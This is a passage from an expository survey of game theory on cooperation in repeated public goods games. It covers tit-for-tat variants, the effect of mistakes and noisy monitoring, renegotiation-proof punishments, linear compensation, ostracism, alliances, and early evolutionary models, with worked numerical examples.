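Govaert and Cao prove that no strategy in this family can enforce exact equality between a player's payoff and the average when later payoffs are discounted. Proportional tit-for-tat always responds one round late, so if the others stop contributing, the player still contributes in one round when they do not. A later gain of the same size does not make up for this loss, because it is discounted. The expected shortfall over the whole game is at most c, the cost of one contribution.

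Proportional tit-for-tat thus becomes slightly generous. In the four-player game with δ = 0.9, for every 1 that the player's own payoff falls below the full-contribution level, the others' average payoff falls 0.85 below it. By Govaert and Cao's formula, no generous strategy of this kind can get closer to equal payoffs at that discount factor.

Discounting also means proportional tit-for-tat supports full contribution only if players are patient enough. To find the threshold, suppose everyone else uses the strategy and Ann makes one extra contribution. It costs her c(1 − r/n), net of the share she gets back.

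In the next round, each of the n − 1 other players copies Ann with probability 1/(n − 1), so her contribution brings about one more contribution on average. In the round after that, the other players may copy this new contribution. Its maker does not copy it, which leaves n − 2 players who each do so with probability 1/(n − 1). The expected number of extra contributions in that round is therefore λ = (n − 2)/(n − 1). It is λ² in the next round, then λ³, and so on. Each of these contributions is worth rc/n to Ann, so after discounting she gets back

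(rc/n)(δ + δ²λ + δ³λ² + …) = (rc/n) · δ/(1 − δλ).

Contributing pays if this is at least c(1 − r/n), which simplifies to

δ ≥ (n − r)/(r + (n − r)λ).

With two players λ is zero, and the formula gives the earlier threshold of (2 − r)/r. For larger groups, proportional tit-for-tat requires more patience than the grim trigger:

| Players | Grim trigger, r = 1.6 | Proportional, r = 1.6 | Grim trigger, r/n = 0.4 | Proportional, r/n = 0.4 |
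|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

For r = 1.6, small differences in the threshold can mean large differences in how long the game must last. If δ is the chance of another round, a threshold of 0.75 means the game must last four rounds on average. The thresholds for ten and 100 players correspond to about 14 and 163 rounds, and the required length grows roughly in proportion to group size. With the grim trigger, an average of 2.7 rounds is enough for a group of any size.

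Large groups need so much patience because they punish slowly. Suppose one player never contributes and all the others use proportional tit-for-tat. In a group of four, the chance that each of the others contributes falls from 100 per cent in the first round to 67, 44 and 30 per cent in the next three. In a group of 100, that chance takes about 68 rounds to halve, because the defector is only one of the 99 players each of them might copy.

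If the marginal return stays at 0.4 as the group grows, the threshold for proportional tit-for-tat falls, but only towards 0.6. Under the grim trigger, a defector in a larger group loses more contributions, each worth as much as before, but a defection under proportional tit-for-tat reduces total contributions by at most about one per round, whatever the group's size.

Govaert and Cao derive the lowest discount factor at which any generous zero-determinant strategy can be a Nash equilibrium in the public goods game, and their expression is algebraically equal to the threshold above. A player can be more generous than proportional tit-for-tat, up to a limit, but this doesn't reduce the patience the group needs.

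### Why players would not carry out the proportional threat

Each extra contribution costs Ann the same and brings back the same expected amount whether the group has always contributed or has just seen several defections, so her best reply is the same after every history. She should always contribute above the threshold and always defect below it.

Proportional tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium above the threshold because everyone contributes in every round. After a defection, however, the strategy requires players to defect with some probability, although each would do better to contribute. At δ = 0.9 in the four-player game, an extra contribution costs 0.6 and brings back 0.9 on average, so Ben would lose 0.3 by withholding his contribution to punish Ann. The strategy is therefore subgame perfect only at the threshold, where players do equally well by contributing and by defecting. The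 two-player version had the same weakness.

This reasoning works because the game is additive, meaning that a player's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's move. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) uses the same property to study two players who react only to each other's last move, without discounting. It identifies every Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same such rule, for games with any finite number of possible moves. If the only moves are to contribute and to defect, there are three classes of equilibrium. In the first, both players always end up contributing, and in the second, both end up defecting. In the third, the other player's rule ensures that each player gets the same payoff whatever they do.

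### How much each player owes

So far, contributing has meant paying a fixed cost c, which makes it clear whether a player has done their part. But many groups let members contribute any amount, and some members benefit more than others. In such groups, players need to agree on how much each owes before they can reciprocate.

Lichbach (1992), in *The repeated public goods games*, proposed a solution that combines tit-for-tat with the *Lindahl point*, an idea from the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. Each member pays a personal price for every unit of the public good. These prices are set so that together they cover the cost and all members want the same total amount. People who value an additional unit more therefore pay a larger share. Under tit-for-tat, paying less than one's share would count as defection.

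Suppose that four farmers share a canal. Each farmer's benefit is the natural logarithm of the total they spend on it, except that Ann, whose farm is larger, benefits twice as much. At the Lindahl point they spend 5 in total. Ann's price is 0.4 per unit, for a payment of 2, and the other three face a price of 0.2, for a payment of 1 each. At those prices, all four want total spending of 5.

The farmers need to know how much each benefits, but Ann has a reason to understate her benefit. If she convinces the others that she gains no more than they do, the total falls to 4, she contributes only 1, and her payoff rises from 1.22 to 1.77 per round. Tit-for-tat would not deter this, because Ann would be contributing everything the group believes she owes.

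The Lindahl point can also leave some members worse off than they would be without any agreement. In a single round of this game, Ann would spend 2 because the canal is worth so much to her, and the others would pay nothing. Ben would then earn 0.69, compared with 0.61 at the Lindahl point. He, Carla and Dev would prefer the agreement to collapse if Ann then went back to maintaining the canal alone. To keep them paying, she would have to threaten to spend less than is best for her in a single round.

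## What mistakes and hidden contributions do to these equilibria

The equilibria so far assume that players always make the move they intend and can see exactly how many others contributed. But a farmer who meant to help clear the canal may fall ill, and the water level may not show whether someone stayed home. Both problems are worse in larger groups, because more members make more mistakes and a single defection is harder to notice in a large total.

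### How often mistakes end cooperation

Suppose each player has a 1 per cent chance in every round of making the opposite move to the one they intended. If all n players intend to contribute, the probability that they all do so in a given round is 0.99ⁿ. Under the grim trigger, players stop contributing intentionally after the first accidental defection, which happens after about 50 rounds on average with two players, 10 rounds with ten and 1.6 rounds with 100.

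Frequent mistakes also weaken the threat, because players lose less by ending cooperation that would soon have ended anyway. For ten players and r = 1.6, the minimum δ rises from 0.58 to 0.65. With more than 47 players, the grim trigger is not an equilibrium at any discount factor. If the marginal return stays at 0.4 as the group grows, 100 players still have enough to lose for the threat to work, but the higher return doesn't make their cooperation last longer.

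Strict tit-for-tat breaks down at the first mistake in groups of three or more, just as the grim trigger does. Under proportional tit-for-tat, mistakes push the group away from full contribution and from full defection equally, so in a long game players contribute half the time, whatever the group's size. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) shows a similar weakness in an evolutionary model, where simple copying rules lose the whole advantage of repetition as soon as players make any mistakes.

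### Forgiving some defections

Players can reduce the damage by leaving some defections unpunished, as the generous zero-determinant strategies do. Each of these strategies has a slope s, which is how far the others' average payoff falls below the full-contribution level for every 1 that the player's own payoff falls below it. Proportional tit-for-tat has a slope of 1 without discounting, and more generous strategies have lower slopes. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues proved in their 2014 paper that these strategies can sustain full contribution only if s is at least (n − 2)/(n − 1).

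To see why, suppose everyone except Ann uses the same generous strategy. Each of them ends up x below the full-contribution payoff, and Ann ends up y below it. For Ben, the other players are Ann and n − 2 players like himself, so their average shortfall is ((n − 2)x + y)/(n − 1). His strategy makes this equal to sx, which gives

y = ((n − 1)s − (n − 2))x.

If s is below the limit, y is negative whenever x is positive. Ann can then earn more than the full-contribution payoff by defecting at the others' expense.

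The lowest permissible slope is 0 with two players, 0.67 with four, 0.89 with ten and 0.99 with 100. In a large group, Ann's payoff is a small part of the average, so a little leniency towards the average can let her gain a lot.

In one variant of proportional tit-for-tat, for example, each player picks another member at random and copies their last move, but sometimes contributes even if that move was a defection. The table gives the most forgiving version that still deters defection, for r = 1.6, a 1 per cent error rate and no discounting.

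| Players | Share of defections ignored | Share of moves that are contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 99% |
| 4 | 23% | 96% |
| 10 | 5% | 86% |
| 100 | No version works | – |

With more than 31 players, even a version of tit-for-tat that ignores no defections fails. Players recover the value of a contribution only if others keep copying it for many rounds, and mistakes end the copying too early. This result again depends on holding r fixed. If the marginal return stays at 0.4, players can ignore 23 per cent of defections in a group of four and 38 per cent in a group of 100, because each copied contribution still benefits them by the same amount.

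### Starting again together

Suppose four players use the all-or-none strategy, under which they contribute only after a round in which everyone or no one contributed, and Ann defects by mistake. All four, including Ann, defect in the next round because the last one was mixed. Nobody has then contributed, so all four contribute in the round after that. A group of any size recovers in the same way, however many players slipped. All-or-none players always intend the same move because they all respond to whether the whole group was unanimous. Strict tit-for-tat fails here because each player responds to a different set of people.

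Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, extend the strategy to longer memories. Their players contribute only if each of the last k rounds was unanimous, so a defection costs the group k rounds of cooperation. A defector gains c(1 − r/n) once and loses (r − 1)c in each of those rounds. Without discounting, the punishment is long enough if

k ≥ (n − r)/(n(r − 1)).

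For k = 1, this is the condition from the last section, r ≥ 2n/(n + 1). At r = 1.6, one round of punishment is just enough for four players, while groups of 10 or 100 need two rounds. At r = 1.1, ten rounds are enough for a group of any size.

When the condition holds, the strategy is subgame perfect. Someone who contributes during the punishment lowers their own payoff in that round and also makes the round mixed, which prolongs the punishment. Hilbe and colleagues also prove that this is essentially the only strategy that keeps contributing after full contribution, punishes every defection immediately for k rounds, and then returns to full contribution.

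Longer punishments deter more but waste more rounds after a mistake. In the two-player game with a 1 per cent error rate, Hilbe and colleagues calculate that players contribute about 97 per cent of the time with k = 1 and 95 per cent with k = 2. In larger groups, mistakes also interrupt the punishment, and the players have to start it again. With ten players, the figures are 90 and 81 per cent, and with 100 players they are 37 and 14 per cent.

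Mistakes also make the strategy harder to sustain. For 100 players and k = 1, r must be at least 3.7, compared with 1.98 without mistakes. At r = 1.6, no value of k deters defection in groups of more than 47, the same limit as for the grim trigger.

All-or-none players also do badly against someone who never contributes. In the four-player game at r = 1.6, Ann averages 0.6 per round by always defecting, the same as under full contribution, while the other three average 0.1.

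### Keeping count of defections

In *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, Murase and Baek (2018) looked for a strategy that restores full contribution after rare mistakes but never lets another player earn more than its user in the long run. They call such a strategy a *friendly rival* in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020). Its user must forgive accidental defections and punish deliberate ones without knowing which is which.

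Friendly rivals exist for two players, but the known solutions do not carry over directly to three. Like strict tit-for-tat, they fail because when Ben and Carla punish Ann's mistake, each treats the other's punishment as a new offence.

Murase and Baek searched all roughly 1.1 trillion three-player strategies that prescribe definite moves based on the last two rounds. About 3.5 million protect their users from exploitation, but none of those reliably restores full contribution. Among strategies that use the last three rounds, they found at least 256 that do both.

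They also proved that a friendly rival for n players must remember at least n rounds. To avoid exploitation, a player must not keep contributing while anyone else keeps defecting. A group in which everyone defects can therefore return to contributing only if n − 1 players contribute by mistake in the same round, so that the last player sees no other defector. Breakdowns must be even rarer than this, so full contribution has to withstand any n − 1 mistakes. One player might make all of those mistakes in a row, and a player who remembers only n − 1 rounds could not tell that everyone had cooperated before them.

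No computer could search all the strategies for larger groups. In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2021), the same researchers instead constructed a strategy called CAPRI-n, which remembers 2n − 1 rounds. Its name comes from its five rules:

1. **Cooperate.** If everyone contributed in the last round, contribute.
2. **Accept.** If the group last reached full contribution within memory, and nobody has defected more often than you since then, contribute.
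3. **Punish.** If someone has defected more often than you since then, defect.
4. **Recover.** If nobody remembers a round of full contribution, but all players except one contributed in the last round, contribute.
5. **In all other cases, defect.**

The first three rules apply only while no player has defected at least n more times than another within memory. This stops the group from forgiving a player who defects repeatedly.

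Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla all use the strategy, and Ann slips in round 1:

| Round | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects by mistake | contributes | contributes |
| 2 | contributes (accept) | defects (punish) | defects (punish) |
| 3 | contributes | contributes | contributes |

After round 2, each player has defected once, so all three return to contributing, whereas under strict tit-for-tat Ben and Carla would keep punishing each other. At r = 1.6, each player earns 0.6 over the first two rounds, half of what they would have earned if everyone had contributed, so Ann does not profit from her mistake.

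The two properties of a friendly rival are enough to prove that this is an equilibrium. Suppose everyone except Ann uses the strategy. In the long run, each of the others earns at least as much as she does, so if she earned more than the full-contribution payoff, everyone would. That is impossible, because full contribution maximizes the group's total payoff. Ann therefore cannot gain by changing her strategy. This proof works for any r between 1 and n, whereas the all-or-none strategy is an equilibrium only if its punishment is long enough for the particular value of r.

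With an error rate of 0.0001 per move, groups using CAPRI-n reached full contribution in 99.9 per cent of rounds with two players, 99.7 per cent with three and 97.8 per cent with four. Murase and Baek checked the strategy's properties exactly for two and three players, but had to simulate play for four.

These averages describe an endless game, and a real group might wait a very long time for cooperation to return. If everyone is defecting, n − 1 players must contribute by mistake in the same round, which has a probability of about nεⁿ⁻¹ when the error rate is ε. At ε = 0.0001, the average wait is 5,000 rounds for two players, 33 million for three and 250 billion for four. The equilibrium proof also assumes no discounting and vanishingly rare mistakes. For a fixed error rate, Murase and Baek suggest that the strategy may work only up to a certain group size, because more players can go wrong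 in more ways.

CAPRI-n also requires players to track much more than the grim trigger does. In a group of ten, each player must remember 19 rounds and know how often each of the others defected. For the grim trigger and the all-or-none strategy, players need to know only the number of contributions, which they can work out from the total in the pool if that total is accurate.

### When players see only a noisy total

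Suppose that each contribution has a 5 per cent chance of failing to reach the pool, even though the player has paid. Players see the total but not who paid. One defection lowers the total by about 1. Random losses also make the total vary, with a standard deviation of 0.7 for ten players and 2.2 for 100. A defection therefore stands out in the smaller group but is well within the normal variation in the larger one.

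If players punished every shortfall, a group of ten would stop contributing after 2.5 rounds on average, even though nobody had defected. A group of 100 would usually stop after the first round. The players can instead set a cut-off and punish only when the total falls to that level or below. The chances of punishment in a group of ten are as follows:

| Total that triggers punishment | If everyone contributes | If one player defects |
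|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | 40% | 100% |
| 8 or less | 9% | 37% |
| 7 or less | 1% | 7% |

A lower cut-off causes fewer false alarms but catches fewer defectors. Players who rarely catch a defector need a harsher punishment to deter one.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, developed this kind of strategy for a cartel facing uncertain demand. A firm that sees a low price cannot tell whether demand has fallen or another firm has secretly sold more than agreed. When the price falls below a set level, the firms compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement. Since no firm had a reason to cheat, they all know that low demand probably caused the low price. They still have to compete for those periods, because otherwise cheating would become profitable.

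The same approach works for ten players with r = 1.6 and δ = 0.95, if they stop contributing whenever the total is 8 or less. The punishment must last at least 18 rounds to deter defection. The game is then worth about 5.2 to each player at the start, compared with 3.9 if the punishment were permanent and 10.4 if they could contribute forever without needing to punish. A temporary punishment recovers some of the loss, but noise still halves what the group could have earned.

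Cut-offs work much worse in large groups. If 100 players punish whenever the total is 91 or less, the chance of punishment is 6 per cent when everyone contributes and 12 per cent when one player defects. To deter defection at r = 1.6, they must use a cut-off so low that false alarms almost never occur, and rely on a very large loss when one does. Even with the best cut-off and a permanent punishment, the game must last almost 80,000 rounds on average, compared with about 12 for ten players. Without noise, 2.7 rounds would be enough for 100 players.

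These figures depend on holding r fixed. If the marginal return stays at 0.4 instead, 100 players have so much to lose that a cut-off can deter defection even in a game that lasts two rounds on average.

Bendor and Mookherjee (1987), in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action*, reached a related conclusion about large organisations. In their model, reciprocity can sustain collective action when members can infer individual choices from the group's results, but its value falls quickly once those inferences become uncertain. They propose dividing the group into smaller units whose members reciprocate among themselves, while a central authority rewards or punishes. In the example above, ten teams of ten with separate totals could notice defections that one group of 100 would miss. A later comment, *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*,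 corrects a mathematical error in their model and finds a stronger case for central monitoring than they did.

### When the folk theorem survives

Cut-off triggers punish everyone together, so every false alarm lowers the group's total payoff. A group that can tell whose defection probably caused a low total can instead move future payoffs from that player to the others, which loses less overall. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows when this is possible. If a public signal distinguishes the players' deviations well enough, sufficiently patient players can again sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others can force on them. The main condition is that there are patterns of play in which no two players' deviations affect the signal in exactly the same way.

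Full contribution does not meet this condition when players see only the total, because a defection by Ann has the same effect as one by Ben. But the condition needs to hold only for some pattern of play. Suppose Ann should contribute in 95 per cent of rounds and Ben in 99 per cent. If Ann stops contributing, the average total falls by almost 1. Ben could lower the average by the same amount by contributing less often, but the totals would then vary by a different amount. If there are at least three players and each contributes at a different rate, players can in principle use the totals to tell one player's deviation from another's. Patient players can therefore get close to full contribution by occasionally defecting on purpose.

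The theorem holds the group's size fixed and lets δ approach 1, so it does not show how patient players in a large group must be. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, instead hold δ fixed. If each player's move has very little effect on the probability of any signal, every equilibrium stays close to equilibrium play in the one-round game. They argue that this condition is common in large groups where one person's move has little effect on anyone else's payoff. In the public goods game with r fixed, their result would mean that players almost always defect.

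Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, connect the two results by letting group size, patience and the amount of information vary together. Without noise, a single yes-or-no signal of whether everyone contributed can support cooperation in a group of any size. When independent noise affects each player's move, the information needed for cooperation at a given discount factor grows in proportion to the number of players. This assumes that the range of payoffs does not grow with the group, as when r is fixed.

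A total contains far less information than that. It can take n + 1 values, so it provides at most 3.5 bits per round for ten players and 6.7 bits for 100, which is only about twice as much for a group ten times as large. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if the players also rely on collective punishments such as cut-off triggers, the patience they need, measured by 1/(1 − δ), grows exponentially with group size.

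Random audits, in which the group publicly checks a few randomly chosen members each round, come close to the best a group can do with limited information. If the group checks a fixed share of its members, Sugaya and Wolitzky's results imply that 1/(1 − δ) needs to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the group's size. The group can mistake a lost contribution for a defection, but an audit shows whose contribution was missing, so the group can direct its punishment at that member.

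## Whether a group would carry out its threat, and whether it can aim it

An audit can show a group who defected, but if the others respond by contributing less, they still hurt themselves as well as the defector. Once the defection is over, all of them would gain by forgiving it and cooperating again, so the threat does not deter a player who expects forgiveness.

In a game with five players, a contribution cost of 1 and a multiplication factor of 3, each contribution is worth 0.6 to every player. If all five contribute, each earns 2. Suppose Ann defects in round 1 and earns 2.4, while the other four contribute and earn 1.4 each. Under the grim trigger, everyone then earns 0 instead of 2 in every later round. The threat deters Ann if δ is at least 1/6, but four-fifths of the later losses fall on the four who contributed.

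### Why the whole group would rather forgive

Before round 2, Ann could propose that the group overlook her defection this once. Farrell and Maskin point out that the group has no good reason to refuse. The players contributed in round 1 because they believed they could sustain cooperation, and one defection doesn't change what the pool can produce.

They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if there are no two histories for which every player strictly prefers the play it prescribes after one to the play it prescribes after the other. The grim trigger fails this test because all five players prefer full contribution to the punishment. The all-or-none strategy also fails, even though its punishment lasts only one round, because everyone would gain 2 by skipping that round.

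Always defecting is weakly renegotiation-proof, since play is the same after every history and players have nothing better to return to. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a strong version, which rules out any equilibrium that at some point leaves everyone worse off than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would.

Some theorists doubt that groups would forgive so easily. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Geir Asheim in which agreeing to forgive is risky. One player could accept the new agreement, defect on it and then insist on returning to the old rules. Those rules punish nobody when both players have broken them at once, so the defector would go unpunished.

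### Punishments that somebody wants to carry out

With two players, the innocent player can profit from the punishment. In the earlier game with r = 1.5, suppose Ann defects and must then contribute for one round while Ben defects. Ben earns 0.75 instead of 0.5, so he would not agree to skip the punishment. Ann earns −0.25, but if she doesn't contribute, the punishment starts again. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that patient players can sustain every outcome of the ordinary folk theorem with punishments that benefit the punisher. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) adds that cooperation needs no more patience than before, so the threshold in this game is still 1/3.

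The same punishment usually fails in a group. If Ann contributes alone in the five-player game, each of the others earns 0.6, but would earn 2 if they forgave her. They prefer to punish only if r/n is at least r − 1, that is, if r is at most n/(n − 1). This limit is 1.25 for five players and 1.01 for 100. The threat is therefore credible only when full contribution earns each member very little.

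Research on environmental treaties has produced similarly pessimistic results, which Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011) review in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*. They report that early studies, including a 1994 paper by the economist Scott Barrett, found large stable coalitions unlikely, particularly when those coalitions would benefit their members. Later models, including one in Barrett's 1999 paper, treat treaties as repeated games. In most of these models, more than a few countries are unlikely to cooperate because the threat that everyone will defect is not credible.

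One of the later models, by Froyn and Hovi, gives a more hopeful result, which is that the threat can be credible if only a few countries defect in response. In the five-player game, the group could punish Ann by letting Ben contribute nothing in the next round while everyone else, including Ann, contributes. Ben would earn 2.4 instead of 2, so he would veto any proposal to forgive her. Ann would earn 1.4 instead of 2, and this loss of 0.6 is enough to cancel her gain of 0.4 from defecting if δ is at least 2/3.

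This punishment is weakly renegotiation-proof, but Carla, Dev and Ella lose as much from it as Ann does. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definition is right for more than two players, because it considers only agreements that include everyone, and smaller coalitions may also renegotiate. For instance, after a breakdown under the grim trigger, any two of the five players could contribute together and earn 0.2 each instead of 0.

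### Making the defector contribute more

Heitzig and colleagues propose a strategy called *linear compensation*, under which a member who falls short owes more in the next round and the others owe less. They designed it for countries that have agreed to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Each member's next contribution is

agreed share + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall).

The adjustments add up to zero, so the total owed never changes. This requires members to be able to contribute more than their usual share, which the standard game does not allow. Suppose instead that the five players are farmers who can each do any amount of work on a canal, and that it is completely clear after five days' work. Each day up to the fifth is worth 0.6 to every farmer. If each farmer's share is one day and the factor is 1, Ann's defection leads to the following:

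| Round | Ann owes | Each of the others owes | Ann's payoff | Each other farmer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (she does none) | 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ann gains 0.4 in round 1 and loses 0.8 in round 2, so a factor of 1 deters her if δ is at least 0.5. A less patient group can use a larger factor if its members can contribute as much as the rule requires.

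The farmers would not all agree to renegotiate the punishment. They still do five days' work in total during it, which is best for the group, so any other plan that helped one farmer would hurt another. The four innocent farmers each earn 2.2 during the punishment and would lose by forgiving Ann.

Holding the total constant is essential. Heitzig and colleagues contrast their strategy with the Kyoto Protocol, under which a country that missed its target owed 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period, while the other countries' targets stayed the same. In their model, that rule pushes the total above the optimum, so all countries would gain by agreeing to lower the total. The rule also fails to punish a country that never pays its debt.

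If Ann never works under linear compensation, the others owe 20 per cent less in each round, so they do 0.8 days each, then 0.64, then 0.51. The number of days Ann owes rises towards all five. The threat remains credible only if the others keep expecting her to do the work she owes in the next round, however often she has refused. Heitzig and colleagues defend this expectation by assuming that all players know each other to be rational.

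They also assume that everyone can see all contributions, that members discount the future equally and that they have already agreed on their shares. An extra unit of contribution must cost every member the same. For emissions, an efficient market in permits could achieve this, and trading would also let countries contribute far more or less than their usual share.

When contributions have limits, large shortfalls may go unpunished. Heitzig and colleagues tested a capped version of the strategy in a climate model with 12 world regions. None of the 4,095 possible groups of regions could gain by falling short under one way of dividing the emission cuts, but some groups of industrialised regions could under another, which gave everyone in the world an equal gain. Both divisions failed when the researchers changed how the permit market shared out costs.

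### Expelling the defector

If a group can exclude people from the pool's benefits, it can punish a defector without reducing anyone else's contribution, but it loses the defector's future contributions. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, ask why the others would accept that loss. They begin with a parable in which a tribesman skips a hunt and then argues that everyone will eat better if the tribe lets him stay, but the tribe expels him immediately.

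In the model, players vote before each round, and a single vote is enough to expel someone for that round. The rules require players to contribute and to vote against anyone who has just broken the rules. Failing to vote against a rule-breaker also breaks the rules, as does voting against someone who has done nothing wrong.

Suppose being outside the group for a round gives Ann a payoff of −1.5. If each contribution is still worth 0.6 to every remaining member, the other four earn 1.4 each without her instead of 2, so they would all benefit from keeping her. But Carla can't save Ann by abstaining, because one vote from Ben, Dev or Ella is enough to expel her. Only Carla would be punished for abstaining, by being expelled in the next round.

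Expulsion can sustain contributions even in a game with a known last round. Nobody contributes in that round, so each member earns 0 whatever the group's size, and expelling someone doesn't lower the others' payoffs. They can therefore credibly threaten to expel anyone who defects in the second-to-last round. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so all players contribute in every round except the last.

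The argument depends on members being exactly indifferent about the final vote. If voting reduced their payoffs even slightly, they would not expel anyone in the last round, and cooperation would unravel. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that a slight desire to punish wrongdoers prevents this and makes cooperation the only equilibrium. The model also requires that players would rather belong to a group in which nobody contributes than be expelled.

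Expulsion can also enforce harmful customs. In one of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's examples, six players follow a wasteful custom in the first of two rounds because anyone who abandons it will be expelled. They earn 125 each over the game but could have earned 200 each by ignoring the custom.

### Who pays for each punishment

The table compares what the players earn in the round after Ann's defection. If they forgave her, all five would earn 2.

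| Response | Ann | The others | Would all five rather forgive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 0 | 0 each | Yes |
| Only Ann contributes | −0.4 | 0.6 each | Yes |
| Everyone except Ben contributes | 1.4 | Ben 2.4, the rest 1.4 each | No |
| Ann contributes 1.8 and the others 0.8 each | 1.2 | 2.2 each | No |
| The group expels Ann, with r/n still 0.6 | −1.5 | 1.4 each | Yes |
| The group expels Ann, with r still 3 | −1.5 | 2 each | No |

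Only linear compensation makes the defector bear the whole punishment and leaves every innocent member better off. If each member benefits less in a smaller group, expulsion fails Farrell and Maskin's test, because all five members would gain by agreeing to let Ann stay, even though no single member would want to protect her. If r stays at 3, the remaining four share the pool among fewer people and lose nothing by expelling her.

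### When several members defect together

A Nash equilibrium may not deter members who plan to defect together. Whether joint defection is profitable depends on r. In the five-player game with r = 3, Ann and Ben would earn 1.8 each by defecting together, less than the 2 each they earn by contributing, because each contribution they withhold saves them 1 but lowers their combined return by 1.2.

At r = 1.6, full contribution earns each player 0.6. A lone defector would earn 1.28, while two players who defect together would earn 0.96 each, so a grim trigger that deters a lone defector also deters a pair. But some rules that deter a lone defector let players keep contributing after two others have defected, so a pair could defect forever. Linear compensation avoids this problem because, when all members benefit equally, any factor large enough to deter one defector also deters every larger group.

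*Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games* (Li and Hao, 2018) looks for strategies that let a single player protect cooperation. A player using a *cooperation-enforcing* strategy starts by contributing and continues as long as everyone does. Whatever the other players do, none of them can average more than the full-contribution payoff in the long run, and they can reach it only if everyone contributes.

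Suppose that only Ella uses such a strategy at r = 3. Ann always defects, while Ben, Carla and Dev always contribute. Ann gains 0.4 by defecting but loses 0.6 once Ella stops contributing, so she averages 1.8. Ella also averages 1.8, while Ben, Carla and Dev average only 0.8 each, so the unconditional contributors bear most of the loss.

Ella's strategy works because losing one other player's contribution hurts Ann more than defecting benefits her. This requires r to be greater than n/2. If r stays at 3, a group of six is already too large.

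Li and Hao also prove that a colluding subgroup cannot raise its average payoff. Their proof assumes that everyone outside the subgroup keeps contributing, so it shows that joint defection is unprofitable even if nobody punishes it. When r is above n/2, the payoffs alone deter colluders, and players need the strategy mainly to deter a lone defector.

The results also assume that players observe every move correctly and care only about their long-run average payoffs. Li and Hao describe the strategies as subgame perfect. But when r is above n/2, these include strict tit-for-tat, which is not subgame perfect in groups of three or more if players discount later payoffs.

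### What an alliance can control

Murase and Baek note that one player has very limited control over the others in a large group. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues showed in 2014 that players can gain more control by forming alliances that use a joint zero-determinant strategy.

Suppose Ben, Carla, Dev and Ella always move together at r = 3. Ann earns at least 2 in rounds when they contribute and at most 0 in rounds when they don't. By adjusting how often they contribute in response to her moves, they can hold her long-run average at any level between 0 and 2, whatever she does.

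Ella can't fix the average payoff of the other four on her own. Their average can be as low as 0.6 when she contributes and as high as 1.4 when she doesn't, so her moves don't reliably raise or lower it. An alliance of two is enough in a group of five, but it can fix the average of the other three only at levels between 0.8 and 1.2. In general, an alliance needs at least (r − 1)/(2r) of the group's members, which at r = 3 is one-third, or 34 players out of 100.

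Allies can also use their power to exploit others. In the five-player game, a lone extortionist can hold the other players' average payoff down to 58 per cent of the extortionist's own, while three allies can hold it down to 17 per cent of theirs.

An alliance controls only the average payoff of the players outside it, so it cannot single out a defector among them. Suppose Ben and Carla fix the other three players' average payoff at 1 per round. If Ann always defects while Dev and Ella always contribute, Ann earns 1.67 per round and Dev and Ella earn 0.67 each.

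## Evolutionary models of reciprocity in groups

The strategies described so far can keep a group contributing once its members use them. Researchers use evolutionary models to study how a strategy could become common, often starting from a population in which nobody contributes. At each step, players form groups and play the repeated game, and then some of them copy others who earned more. In biology, the copying can also represent reproduction, with more successful players leaving more offspring.

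In Hilbe and colleagues' 2015 simulations, a player compares payoffs with someone who earns d more on average, and copies that person's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). A higher β makes copying depend more on the payoff difference. At β = 10, the probability of copying is 0.5 if the other person earns the same amount and 0.73 if they earn 0.1 more. Players also occasionally switch to a random strategy, which introduces strategies that nobody was using.

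A strategy *invades* if it spreads when only a few players use it. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if no other strategy can invade once everyone uses it. If two strategies earn the same payoff, one can still replace the other by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

### Why conditional contributors have trouble getting started

Joshi's *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes* (1987) and Boyd and Richerson's *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988) are early studies of how threshold tit-for-tat fares against players who always defect. They showed that strict versions of the strategy resist defectors but can't spread when rare, while lenient versions get started more easily but let defectors exploit contributors.

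Suppose a fraction p of the population uses strict tit-for-tat, everyone else always defects, and groups form at random. A player who uses strict tit-for-tat gives up c(1 − r/n) in the first round by contributing. This brings a later benefit only if all n − 1 other members use the same strategy, which has a probability of pⁿ⁻¹. The strategy therefore spreads only if

pⁿ⁻¹ · δ(r − 1)/(1 − δ) > 1 − r/n.

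At δ = 0.9, it must already have the following share of the population before it starts to grow:

| Players in a group | Share needed, r = 1.6 | Share needed, r/n = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | – |
| 4 | 48% | 48% |
| 10 | 81% | 66% |
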